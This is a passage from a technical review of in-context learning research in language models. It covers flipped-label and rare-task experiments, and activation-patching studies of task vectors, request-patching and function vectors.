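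Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the task. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters performed at about chance, while the one with 540 billion did better. This comparison is the clearest evidence that size matters, because the three PaLM models shared the same training data. OpenAI had not published the sizes of several of the other models, which may also have differed in training.

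Later studies make the role of size less clear. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on up to eight demonstrations. With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label for 47.4% of film-review sentences in one dataset and the flipped label for 52.6%, so it followed neither the usual nor the flipped meaning reliably. Krishna Kumar also reports that no answer matched both the true label and the flipped one, but none could, because the two labels always differ.

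By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned flipped-label tasks from the prompt, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so model size alone can't explain the disagreement.

Even when models adapt, their earlier associations continue to affect the answers. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared LLaMA and Falcon models on default and flipped labels, using the longest prompts available for each task, and found that the models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels. In *ICLR* (2025), researchers invented new links between days of the week and generated sequences from them. With enough context, a model predicted well using the new links, but the usual circular order of the days still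 dominated its hidden states, and the new arrangement appeared only in weaker directions.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

These results suggest that demonstrations can help in two ways. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call them task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels, without using their pairing, and then relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, it uses the pairs to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels.

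To separate recognizing a task from learning it from the prompt's examples, Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, so only recognition could help. The third replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as "0" and "1", and removed any wording that described the task. Because models already associate "0" with negative meanings, the researchers assigned the symbols at random for each prompt. A model could then answer correctly only by using the pairs of inputs and symbols in the prompt.

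They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as demonstrations were added. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, but large models improved steadily with more of them. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with the ordinary labels.

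The random-label score may underestimate recognition in large models, because random pairs may mislead a model that can learn from them, even when it has correctly recognised the task. The symbol test can also involve recognition. A model that maps good reviews to "1" may recognise sentiment as usual and then rename the result, and Pan and colleagues accept that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. Progress was slower on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a harder task than sentiment, which suggests that the new mapping builds on abilities the model already has.

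*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that models in which they compete more strongly do worse at in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links the two abilities to particular attention heads.

### Common tasks and probable answers

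Wrong labels in a prompt conflict with associations the model learned earlier. The training objective could also affect how a model does on a task even when nothing in the prompt is misleading. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression*, using tasks with a single correct answer that a simple procedure can find. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common in internet text and when the correct answer is probable text.

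One of the tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. The prompt stated the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with every other shift.

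Other tasks showed the same pattern, as GPT-4's accuracy on common and rare versions shows:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | Invented variant | 13% |

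The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The invented variant of Pig Latin differs only in adding "-uv" to words instead of "-ay". Sorting numbers is a useful control for sorting words alphabetically. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

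McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer while keeping the task fixed. They started with 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length to make less probable versions, and shuffled the words of those versions to make the least probable ones. GPT-4 restored reversed sentences correctly 97% of the time when the answer was an original sentence and 53% when it was a shuffled one. It decoded Pig Latin correctly 83% and 28% of the time, respectively. The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded messages by shifting each letter 13 places, it was right 21% of the time for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

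GPT-4's errors also tended towards familiar text. The researchers changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but implausible one, encoded the result with a shift of 13, and asked GPT-4 to decode it. When the message ended "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". It made this kind of correction more often than it gave the right answer. With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced well-known quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

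McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input under the task, and the second measures how probable the candidate is as text. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Given "bjy", an exact decoder assigns "own" a likelihood of zero and so rules it out, however common the word is. Suppose an imperfect decoder finds "bjy" 100 times as likely under "owl" as under "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as probable in the sentence being decoded. The decoder then favours "own" by 10 to 1. If it improves until the likelihood ratio is 100,000 to 1, it favours "owl" by 100 to 1 with the same prior.

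This prior is over answers, while the prior in the Bayesian account of in-context learning is over tasks. A prior over tasks could help explain why rare versions of a task are harder, but lack of practice is the simpler explanation for the rare cipher shifts. The cipher prompts named the shift, so a model that understood them had no reason to be unsure about the task.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

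Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested the same idea in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) with "counterfactual tasks", which keep the general method of a familiar task but change one of its assumptions. Their 11 tasks included addition in base 9 instead of base 10, a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. A model with a general method for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

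A model might also fail because it hasn't understood the changed rule, so the researchers added easier questions that test only the rule. For base 9, they asked for the number after a given one, which shows whether the model carries at the right point.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models have some general skill at these tasks but also rely on methods that work only under the usual assumptions. They also found that performance on the ordinary and changed versions was correlated. One possible reason is that a model works out the ordinary answer and then corrects it. Researchers later found this process inside a model doing addition with every answer off by one.

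Both studies compared tasks that already differ in how common they are, so something else about the rare versions could have made them harder. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted examples of number comparison and modular addition into the training text at chosen frequencies. The larger models learned the tasks even when examples were rare, and the smaller ones did not. Frequency in training therefore affects whether a model learns a task, but a larger model can learn a task that is too rare for a smaller one to learn.

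### How far the effect has shrunk

GPT-4 and its contemporaries are now several generations old. The latest direct rerun of the cipher and sorting tests appears to be in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

For o1-preview, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, it formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, though it used far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter ones. The gap returned on harder items. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

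The accuracy of o1-preview still depended on how probable the answer was. On shift ciphers, the model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4.

The improvement shows little about how a network computes an answer in a single pass. A reasoning model can decode a message one letter at a time and read its own earlier steps, so each step may be easy and familiar even if the whole task is rare. McCoy and colleagues could see how many reasoning tokens o1-preview used, but not the tokens themselves.

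Newer models have been given different tests. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure programming languages, with full documentation in the prompt, the best score was 11.2%. Adding three solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

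Rarity doesn't explain this whole gap, because the inventors of these languages made them hard to use on purpose. Results within the group don't follow rarity closely either. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public code repositories for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98. The models did best in Befunge-98, and none solved any problems in Whitespace. The results do show that models from early 2026 could master a method in one language and still fail to transfer it to another that the prompt described.

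*The Illusion of What If* (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect at working out the consequences of hypothetical changes to the world. Its open-ended questions test causal reasoning over many steps, so the results are weak evidence about how models handle rare versions of simple tasks.

Word frequency still matters in simpler tests. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) uses pairs of sentences and tests whether a model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Accuracy fell with rare words for every model, even after the researchers matched the sentences for length in tokens. But rare words reduced one kind of error, in which a noun in a relative clause leads a model to favor a singular verb where a plural is needed, or the reverse. Such nouns lowered accuracy by a median of 24.3 points with common words and 17.1 with the rarest. Familiar word combinations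 may have been interfering with agreement, and rare words would have weakened that interference.

Models sometimes fail at simple tasks for reasons other than the answer being improbable. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested how accurately three frontier models copied sequences built by repeating a short block up to a length of 1,000 and then changing some tokens at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetitions were intact, even though such text is more predictable. A likely reason is that they lost their place among identical passages.

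### Why the answers can't settle the mechanism

Sensitivity to probability is consistent with both the continuation account and task execution. A system that only continues familiar text should do best when the answer is familiar. The "owl" calculation gives the same result for a system that executes the task by decoding each letter, makes occasional mistakes, and weighs the candidates by how plausible they are in the sentence.

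Suppose one network has memorised which encoded fragments go with which words, and another has learned to move letters by a given number of places. Both could do better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2, because the first has stored more fragments for 13 and the second was trained on more examples of it. Both could also wrongly answer "own" when the correct answer is "owl". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave like a system that computes a likelihood and a prior, not that they compute either one.

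*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that models copy sequences from the prompt less accurately when the tokens are rare. The rule for copying is the same for every token, so a model that does worse on rare items may still have a general mechanism that works less reliably on them.

A prior estimated from a model's answers is equally ambiguous. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, but the models assigned uneven probabilities, and one Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift. This might reflect a belief about which ciphers are common or a preference for certain numbers as answers. Cheng and colleagues describe the prior as a summary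 of behaviour, not as something stored in the model. Their method would produce a prior for any network that assigns probabilities to the 26 shifts.

Behaviour can still rule out some explanations. A model that follows flipped labels, or learns arbitrary symbols for its answers, must be using the pairs in the prompt. GPT-4 succeeded with shifts of 1 and 3 but failed with a shift of 2, which is hard to explain if it uses a single reliable procedure for every shift. But a model may combine stored answers with computed ones.

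The antonym example is ambiguous in the same way. If a model answers "fast →" with "slow" but fails on a rare adjective, it may have memorised the common pair, or it may represent the task correctly but lack information about the rare word. Testing more prompts would narrow the possibilities, but a large enough store of associations could reproduce any finite set of answers. Activation patching is a more direct test of whether the model represents the task.

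## Moving whole hidden states from one prompt to another

If a model forms a representation of the task from its demonstrations, researchers should be able to copy that representation into a prompt without demonstrations and get the model to do the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested this by copying the whole residual stream at one token position. Hendel and colleagues call the copied state a task vector, although other researchers had already used that name for a direction in a model's weights.

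### Separating the task from the query

Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query, and T([S, x]) for the model's answer when it receives both. Hendel and colleagues propose that

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here A turns the demonstrations into a vector, θ = A(S), without using the query. Then f computes the answer from θ and the query, without using the demonstrations again. A transformer doesn't have to work like this, because its attention heads can attend to both the demonstrations and the query at every layer. It could instead find the demonstration most similar to the query and adapt that demonstration's answer.

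In an ordinary run, the state at the final arrow may contain information about the query, and later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues used the following procedure to keep the query and the demonstrations separate.

1. Run the model on the demonstrations and a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Save the state at the final arrow after layer L. This is θ.
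3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replace the state at the arrow after layer L with θ.
4. Let the remaining layers compute an answer. The right one is "Yellow".

If the saved state contained a finished answer, the model would give the colour of a plum. The later layers also have to read "Corn" again from its own position.

If L is too low, the hidden state at the arrow presumably doesn't yet contain enough information from the demonstrations, and if L is too high, too few layers remain to process the query. Hendel and colleagues chose the best layer for each model on separate data. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, despite their different sizes.

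The experiments covered 18 tasks, all with single-token answers, and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families. With a task vector and no demonstrations, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy. With neither, they reached only 10–20%. The results for LLaMA 13B show how much the tasks differed:

| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Query with demonstrations |
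|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| First item of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |

Hendel and colleagues also made 50 vectors per task from different demonstrations and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. Some of this closeness could come from the words in the prompts, since every set of capital-city demonstrations contains countries and cities.

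To see what the vectors contain, the researchers converted them directly into distributions over tokens. In LLaMA 13B, the top tokens for the French-to-English vector included "English" and "translate", which had not appeared in the prompt. In GPT-J, the country-to-capital vector mostly gave place names, such as London, Paris and Berlin. A vector like that might work by making cities more likely, while the model's ordinary association between France and Paris determines which city it picks.

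### Two tasks in one prompt

In a prompt with no demonstrations, no other task conflicts with the task vector, so the vector might produce the right answer just by making cities or colours more likely. Hendel and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which they gave the model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector for another task that takes the same inputs. For example, the demonstrations might show "a → b" while the inserted vector is for upper-casing. If the prompt ends with "c →", the demonstrated task gives "d" and upper-casing gives "C".

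| Task in the demonstrations | Accuracy on it, no patch | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 0.92 | Upper-casing | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | 0.95 | First item of a list | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | 0.96 | Present to "-ing" form | 0.95 |

This experiment bears more directly than their others on the dispute over how models produce their answers. The model usually did the inserted task, even though every word of the prompt supports the demonstrated task and the later layers can still access the demonstrations. The state at the arrow therefore outweighed the text. If the model had merely continued the visible pattern, it should have answered "d". The test also controls for format better than the earlier one, because the demonstrations already show that a short answer should follow the arrow.

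But it doesn't rule out that the inserted vector merely makes a certain kind of word more likely. Favoring capital letters could turn "c" into "C", and favoring "-ing" forms could turn "go" into "going". The two list tasks avoid this problem because both answers are letters from the same list. But the three LLaMA models gave the first item in 77–96% of cases even without demonstrations, so inserting the first-item vector may only have erased the demonstrated task and let the model return to its default. It would have been more informative to insert the last-item vector into a first-item prompt, or to test a conflict between next letter and previous letter, which Hendel and colleagues use to illustrate the test but leave out of their reported results.

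*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which the model saw two tokens and had to repeat either the first or the second. Without demonstrations, it followed the first rule 1% of the time and the second 8%. Copying in the outputs of 16 of its 208 attention heads from prompts with ten demonstrations raised these figures to 56% and 73%. The same two tokens could therefore produce either answer, depending on which rule the source prompt had demonstrated.

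A general push towards some type of word would not explain this. But the source prompts ended in the same two tokens, so the copied outputs might have contained the answer itself. Copying only the outputs of the heads that retrieve the answer gave 18% on the first rule, which suggests that a copied answer was not the whole explanation.

### Asking one prompt's question about another prompt's text

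In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) copied the residual stream at the last token of a source prompt into a target prompt, one layer at a time. Each prompt contains a text and asks for one item from it. In one example, the source prompt tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, and the target prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name.

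In Pythia-2.8b, patching before layer 13 had no effect, so the model would still answer "Bob". Patching after layer 27 transferred the source's finished answer, "London". But patching at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the source's question from the target's text, so it would say "Paris". It did this as accurately as it normally answered questions. Variengien and Winsor call this effect request-patching.

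"Paris" is not the right answer to either original prompt. The word doesn't appear in the source prompt, so the copied state can't have contained it, and the target prompt made a different request. The model had to combine the request from the source prompt with the text of the target prompt.

The researchers tested 18 open models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 sets of prompts covering areas such as story questions, translation and code. They kept the 106 model-task pairs in which the model was normally more than 70% accurate. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means answering a random request about the target text and 1 means the model's usual probability for a correct answer. At the best layer for each pair, the score was at least 0.7 in 98 of the 106. Alexandre Variengien adds in a LessWrong forum post that it exceeded 0.9 in 56 of them.

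Some of the tasks address the objection about kinds of words. In one, the prompt says how many blue, red and green pencils someone has, and the model must give one of those numbers. Making numbers more likely would not select the right answer, because all the candidates are numbers. Request-patching worked on these tasks too. It also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the effect did not depend on the two prompts having the same layout.

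#### What the later layers did

Variengien and Winsor took a hidden state from a prompt that asked for a character's name and inserted it into a prompt that asked for the season of a story. Pythia-2.8b then gave the character's name from the second prompt's story with an average probability of 0.69, and the season with a probability near zero. Because a patched model could reach the right answer in some unnatural way, they compared it with an unpatched model given ordinary prompts that asked for the name in those same stories.

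The attention heads behaved similarly in both cases. Heads that had attended to the season stopped doing so, and others attended to the name. The heads' attention to the name was 7% lower on average than with the ordinary prompts, and their direct effect on its logit was 11% lower. The copied state had therefore changed which parts of the prompt the later layers took information from, which a fixed boost to certain output words would not explain.

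Redirecting attention alone was not sufficient. When the researchers forced all the heads to attend as they would for the name question but left the rest of the model's state unchanged, the name's probability was only 0.14. The MLPs contributed less than usual, perhaps because they still had access to the original request and counteracted the mismatched answer.

The division between reading the request and finding the answer was clear across layers but not across individual components. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of the components that contributed most to the answer. Repeated measurements on the same prompts gave an overlap of up to 83%, so measurement noise explains little of the difference. Some heads retrieved the city only when it had a particular name, such as Valencia. Alexandre Variengien cautions that the layer where patching works best may not be where the model computes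 the request, because the model may work it out at earlier tokens and only later copy it to the last position.

#### What counts as the request

Request-patching was weakest on a task where the model has to repeat a pattern it has seen before. The eight exceptions came from large models on this task. Variengien and Winsor suspect that large models have enough attention heads to work out the request and find the answer in the same layers, so no layer separates the two steps.

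The same task shows how specific a copied state can be. In one case, the source text contained "A: Z, B: K" and then repeated the pattern up to "B:". The target text contained "B: 3, C: E" and then repeated the pattern up to "C:". If the state had contained the general rule "repeat what came next last time", the patched model should have answered "E". It answered "3", so the state seems to have encoded something like "find what follows B". Variengien and Winsor did not use a dummy query to remove such details. Their results show that a model can represent a request separately from the text it applies to, but the request may include a particular item to look up.

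Request-patching can also override misleading text, much as task vectors overrode demonstrations. The researchers inserted a Russian sentence with the wrong city as the setting seven times into each story. Pythia-12b's accuracy at naming the right city was 15.5%, but rose to 97.5% when they copied in the request from a single clean prompt.

### Changing the language and the concept separately

Translation requires determining two separate things, what to say and which language to say it in. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to find when a model determines each. In the source prompts, the task was to translate a word such as "book" from German into Italian, and in the target prompts it was to translate a different word, such as "lemon", from French into Chinese. Each prompt included five demonstrations.

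The researchers copied the state at the last token into the target at one layer at a time, using 200 pairs of prompts. In Llama 2 7B, the result depended on the layer in the same way as in the story experiment:

| Experiment | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Pythia-2.8b | "Bob", the target's own answer | "Paris", the source's question about the target's story | "London", the source's answer |
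| Translation, Llama 2 7B | "Lemon" in Chinese | "Limone", lemon in Italian | "Libro", book in Italian |

For translation, the middle range was roughly layers 12 to 16, where the copied state already contained the output language but not yet the word to translate. The model therefore translated "lemon" from the target prompt into the source prompt's output language. From about layer 17, the state also contained the source prompt's concept.

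The order varies across models and tasks. The middle range was less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models compute language and concept in layers that overlap more. Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual questions in several languages that found the opposite order.

#### From separate depths to shared concepts

Finding that language and concept arrive at different depths doesn't show that the concept is independent of language. The model might first select Italian as the output language, then form a German-specific representation of "Buch" and convert it with a German-to-Italian translation procedure. Or it might represent the concept of a book in a form that many languages share, then express it in Italian.

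To decide between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the representations of a concept across languages. Suppose the state for a word is the sum of a part for the concept, z_C, and a part for the language, z_i. The average over k languages is then

z_C + (1/k) Σ_i z_i

Averaging the hidden states keeps the concept part and blends the language parts. If a model instead kept separate German, Dutch and Russian versions of the concept, the average could be a mixture that no translation procedure could use.

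This time, the researchers copied the states at the word to be translated rather than at the end of the prompt. They averaged these states across five source prompts with different pairs of languages, then used the averages to replace the states at the French word in the French-to-Chinese prompt, from a given layer onwards. Llama 2 7B still produced the source concept in Chinese, and with a higher probability than when the states came from a single prompt. Averaging across five prompts with the same pair of languages did not raise the probability, so the increase came from the variety of languages.

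One of the five source words was Chinese, which may explain part of the increase. But the model also produced the Chinese word from a single state for a German word. The researchers also inserted averaged states into a prompt that asks for definitions. The model wrote English definitions from averages that included no English words. These definitions scored at least as high on a measure of similarity to dictionary definitions as the ones it wrote when given the word normally.

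These results are good evidence that the models represent simple concepts in a form shared across several languages. That form may still be closer to some languages than to others. Earlier work by four of the same researchers found that intermediate states in Llama 2 often decode to English words first, even when neither the input nor the output is English. The tests used concrete, everyday words, and the results might differ for words without a close equivalent in other languages.

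The first experiment is more relevant to task execution. In the middle layers, the last token's hidden state worked much like a task vector for "translate into Italian", and the later layers applied it to a word they had to retrieve from elsewhere in the prompt.

### When a model stops needing the demonstrations

In all these experiments, the researchers inserted a state from another run, which may have led the model to behave unusually. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) avoided this in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* They let the model attend to the demonstrations in the lower layers, then blocked attention to them from a chosen layer onwards by setting the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. If the model still does the task, the lower layers must already have extracted the information it needs from the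 demonstrations.

The main task was to translate whole sentences between English and French. Each prompt had five demonstrations, marked only with "Q:" and "A:" so that the labels didn't reveal the languages. When the block started in an early layer, the quality of the translations was close to zero. It rose steeply as the researchers moved the start of the block up through a few middle layers, then levelled off:

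| Model | Total layers | Layer where quality levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, into English | 32 | about 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, into French | 32 | about 16 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15–20 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | about 25 |

Varying the number of demonstrations in BLOOM and GPT-Neo had little effect on this layer. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 levelled off at about the same depth as the base version.

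As a control, Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the sentence being translated instead of to the demonstrations. In the Llama 3.1 models, translation quality started to recover at a much later layer, and often levelled off only a few layers before the end. So the models relied on attention to the query for more layers than on attention to the demonstrations. This fits Hendel and colleagues' proposal that models first identify the task and then apply it.

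The depths also roughly agree with the transplant results. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers like Llama 3.1 8B, the output language could be transferred from layer 12. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the match is only approximate.

The pattern was less consistent for writing code. The performance of StarCoder2, a programming model, levelled off at around layer 19 in the 3-billion-parameter version and layers 20–23 in the 7-billion one. Llama 2 did poorly at the task and improved only gradually as the block moved up. A clear transition may therefore require a task the model already does well.

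Blocking attention shows that the model no longer reads the demonstrations, but it doesn't show where the information from them is stored. It could be in one state at the end of the prompt or in several states across the query. The result also doesn't show that a single vector could guide a whole translation, because the model produces a sentence one token at a time and the lower layers can read the demonstrations again for each new token. The information might also be quite simple, since a model that translates well may mainly need the demonstrations to identify the target language.

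### Tasks that one state cannot carry

Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple and that harder ones may need more than a single vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports a simple task on which the method fails. The prompts mix uppercasing with lowercasing, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", so the model has to swap the case of each letter. Llama-7B did this perfectly with ten demonstrations but scored 55% with a task vector. With the vector, it usually produced the right letter but chose the case almost at random. It scored 91% and 99% with task vectors on the two halves of the task separately.

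The researchers' explanation is that an inserted vector works like a single demonstration blended from all the original ones. In a simplified transformer without softmax in its attention, a single demonstration pairing input a with output b gives the prediction matrix W = baᵀ. For any query x, Wx is a multiple of b. Swapping x and y requires Wx = y and Wy = x, so both must be multiples of b, which means y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice to x then gives c²x, which must equal x, so c is 1 or −1. A single demonstration can therefore represent copying (y = x) or reversal (y = −x), but not a general swap.

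Antonyms seem to fit this explanation. They also go in both directions, yet the task vector scored 73%, against 83% with demonstrations. This would follow if the model represented opposites as roughly opposite vectors. But a push towards certain kinds of words would produce the same results. In the case-swapping task, favouring upper or lower case doesn't help, because neither is always right. The antonyms of adjectives are all adjectives, so a push towards adjectives helps in both directions.

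The comparison with a single demonstration also has to account for the fact that the vector blends several demonstrations. Across a wider set of tasks, a vector made from ten demonstrations raised Llama-13B's zero-shot accuracy from 10% to 72%, about the same as the 73% achieved with two ordinary demonstrations.

Other tasks seem to need information from several places in the prompt. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) tested a categorisation task in which the model can find the rule only by comparing several demonstrations. It found no single task vector for this task, but patching the states at the demonstrated answers restored accuracy. On a factual knowledge task, both methods worked, and the states at the answers had their largest effect in earlier layers. The information may start out spread over the demonstrations and come together in one state only for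 some tasks. Position also matters. With other prompts, *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports no transfer from single-position transplants, even though a probe could identify the task perfectly.

Most of the transplants also produced only one token. The definitions that Dumas and colleagues obtained are an exception, but the inserted states supplied the concept, and the task of writing a definition came from the target prompt.

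### Format as well as the rule

A state from a prompt with demonstrations may also contain information about the prompt's format. Dumas and colleagues tested this by taking states from prompts that had the same layout as their translation prompts but paired random words in random languages, so they showed no rule. Inserting these states at the last token at any layer up to 11 didn't reduce Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the target translation.

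The layout did matter. When the source prompt contained only the end of the final line (a label and an opening quotation mark), accuracy fell from layer 4 onwards. When the researchers changed the punctuation and shuffled the source's characters, the model rarely gave the right translation. In these layers, the state at the final quotation mark seems to indicate mainly that an answer belongs there. The model needs this information to do the task, but it is the same for every output language.

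Hendel and colleagues placed task vectors in bare queries such as "Corn →", and accuracy rose from 10–20% to nearly normal levels. Part of that rise may therefore have come from information about the format. A vector from a shuffled-label prompt would be a useful control.

Information about the kind of answer can also be separate from information about the particular pairs in a prompt. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) describes a test for each. In the first, researchers patch a hidden state from a prompt that pairs names with foods into one that pairs names with sports, and check whether foods become more likely. In the second, they patch from a prompt that pairs Tim with basketball into one that pairs Tim with tennis, and check whether the model answers "basketball". A state could pass the first test by making every food more likely, even if it has no information about which food goes with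 which name.

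## Function vectors taken from attention heads

A task vector copies everything in the residual stream at one position, including traces of the format and the query. Information from the demonstrations can reach that position only through attention heads, so Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the task, in order to use their outputs alone. Todd's and Hendel's groups worked independently and posted their papers on the same day.

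The researchers first averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average to zero-shot prompts at layer 12 of GPT-J. The model gave the right antonym for 24.3% of new words. Selecting particular attention heads instead produced a much stronger effect.

### Finding the heads

Here, a_lj(p) is the output of head j in layer l at the last token of prompt p, and P_t is a set of prompts that demonstrate task t and that the model answers correctly. The procedure for GPT-J was as follows.

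1. For each task, average each head's output over 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations:

   ā_lj^t = (1/|P_t|) Σ_p a_lj(p)

2. Run the model on a shuffled-label prompt p̃, replacing one head's output with its average for the task. The rise in the probability of the right answer y is the head's causal indirect effect:

   CIE(a_lj | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_lj := ā_lj^t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

3. Average this effect over 25 shuffled-label prompts per task, then over the tasks, to get the head's average indirect effect.
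4. Keep the ten heads with the largest average effect. Call this set A.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads on one task. The sum is the function vector for that task:

   v_t = Σ_(a_lj in A) ā_lj^t

6. To induce the task in a new prompt, add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, so that h_l becomes h_l + v_t.

The ten heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. They make up about 2% of GPT-J's 448 heads. Todd and colleagues stopped at ten because adding more heads brought little further improvement on most tasks. For Llama 2 (70B), they used 100 of 5,120 heads. Even the strongest head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average.

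The averaging in step 1 should leave very little about "slow" in a vector for antonyms. Step 2 measures probability, so it can also pick out heads that only make adjectives in general more likely. This happens less easily on shuffled-label prompts, because their demonstrations already make adjectives more likely.

The selected heads belong to several layers, but the researchers add the heads' summed outputs at a single layer, about a third of the way through the network. They can do this because every head writes to the same residual stream. Adding each head's average output at its own layer instead worked about equally well overall, though it was worse for translation into French and better for the past tense.

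### Accuracy with and without the vector

The main tests covered six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

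These scores count only queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations, so GPT-J's 57.5% is a share of those queries, not of all queries. If a model could answer 80 of 100 queries with demonstrations, restoring 57.5% of those would give 46 right answers. The filter is reasonable because a vector can't make a model translate a word it hasn't learned. When Todd and colleagues dropped the filter for GPT-J, accuracy fell only slightly, and only on a few tasks.

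The improvement on shuffled-label prompts is the better evidence that the vector encodes the rule. The lower scores on zero-shot prompts suggest that the vector doesn't fully replace the information demonstrations give about the format and kind of answer.

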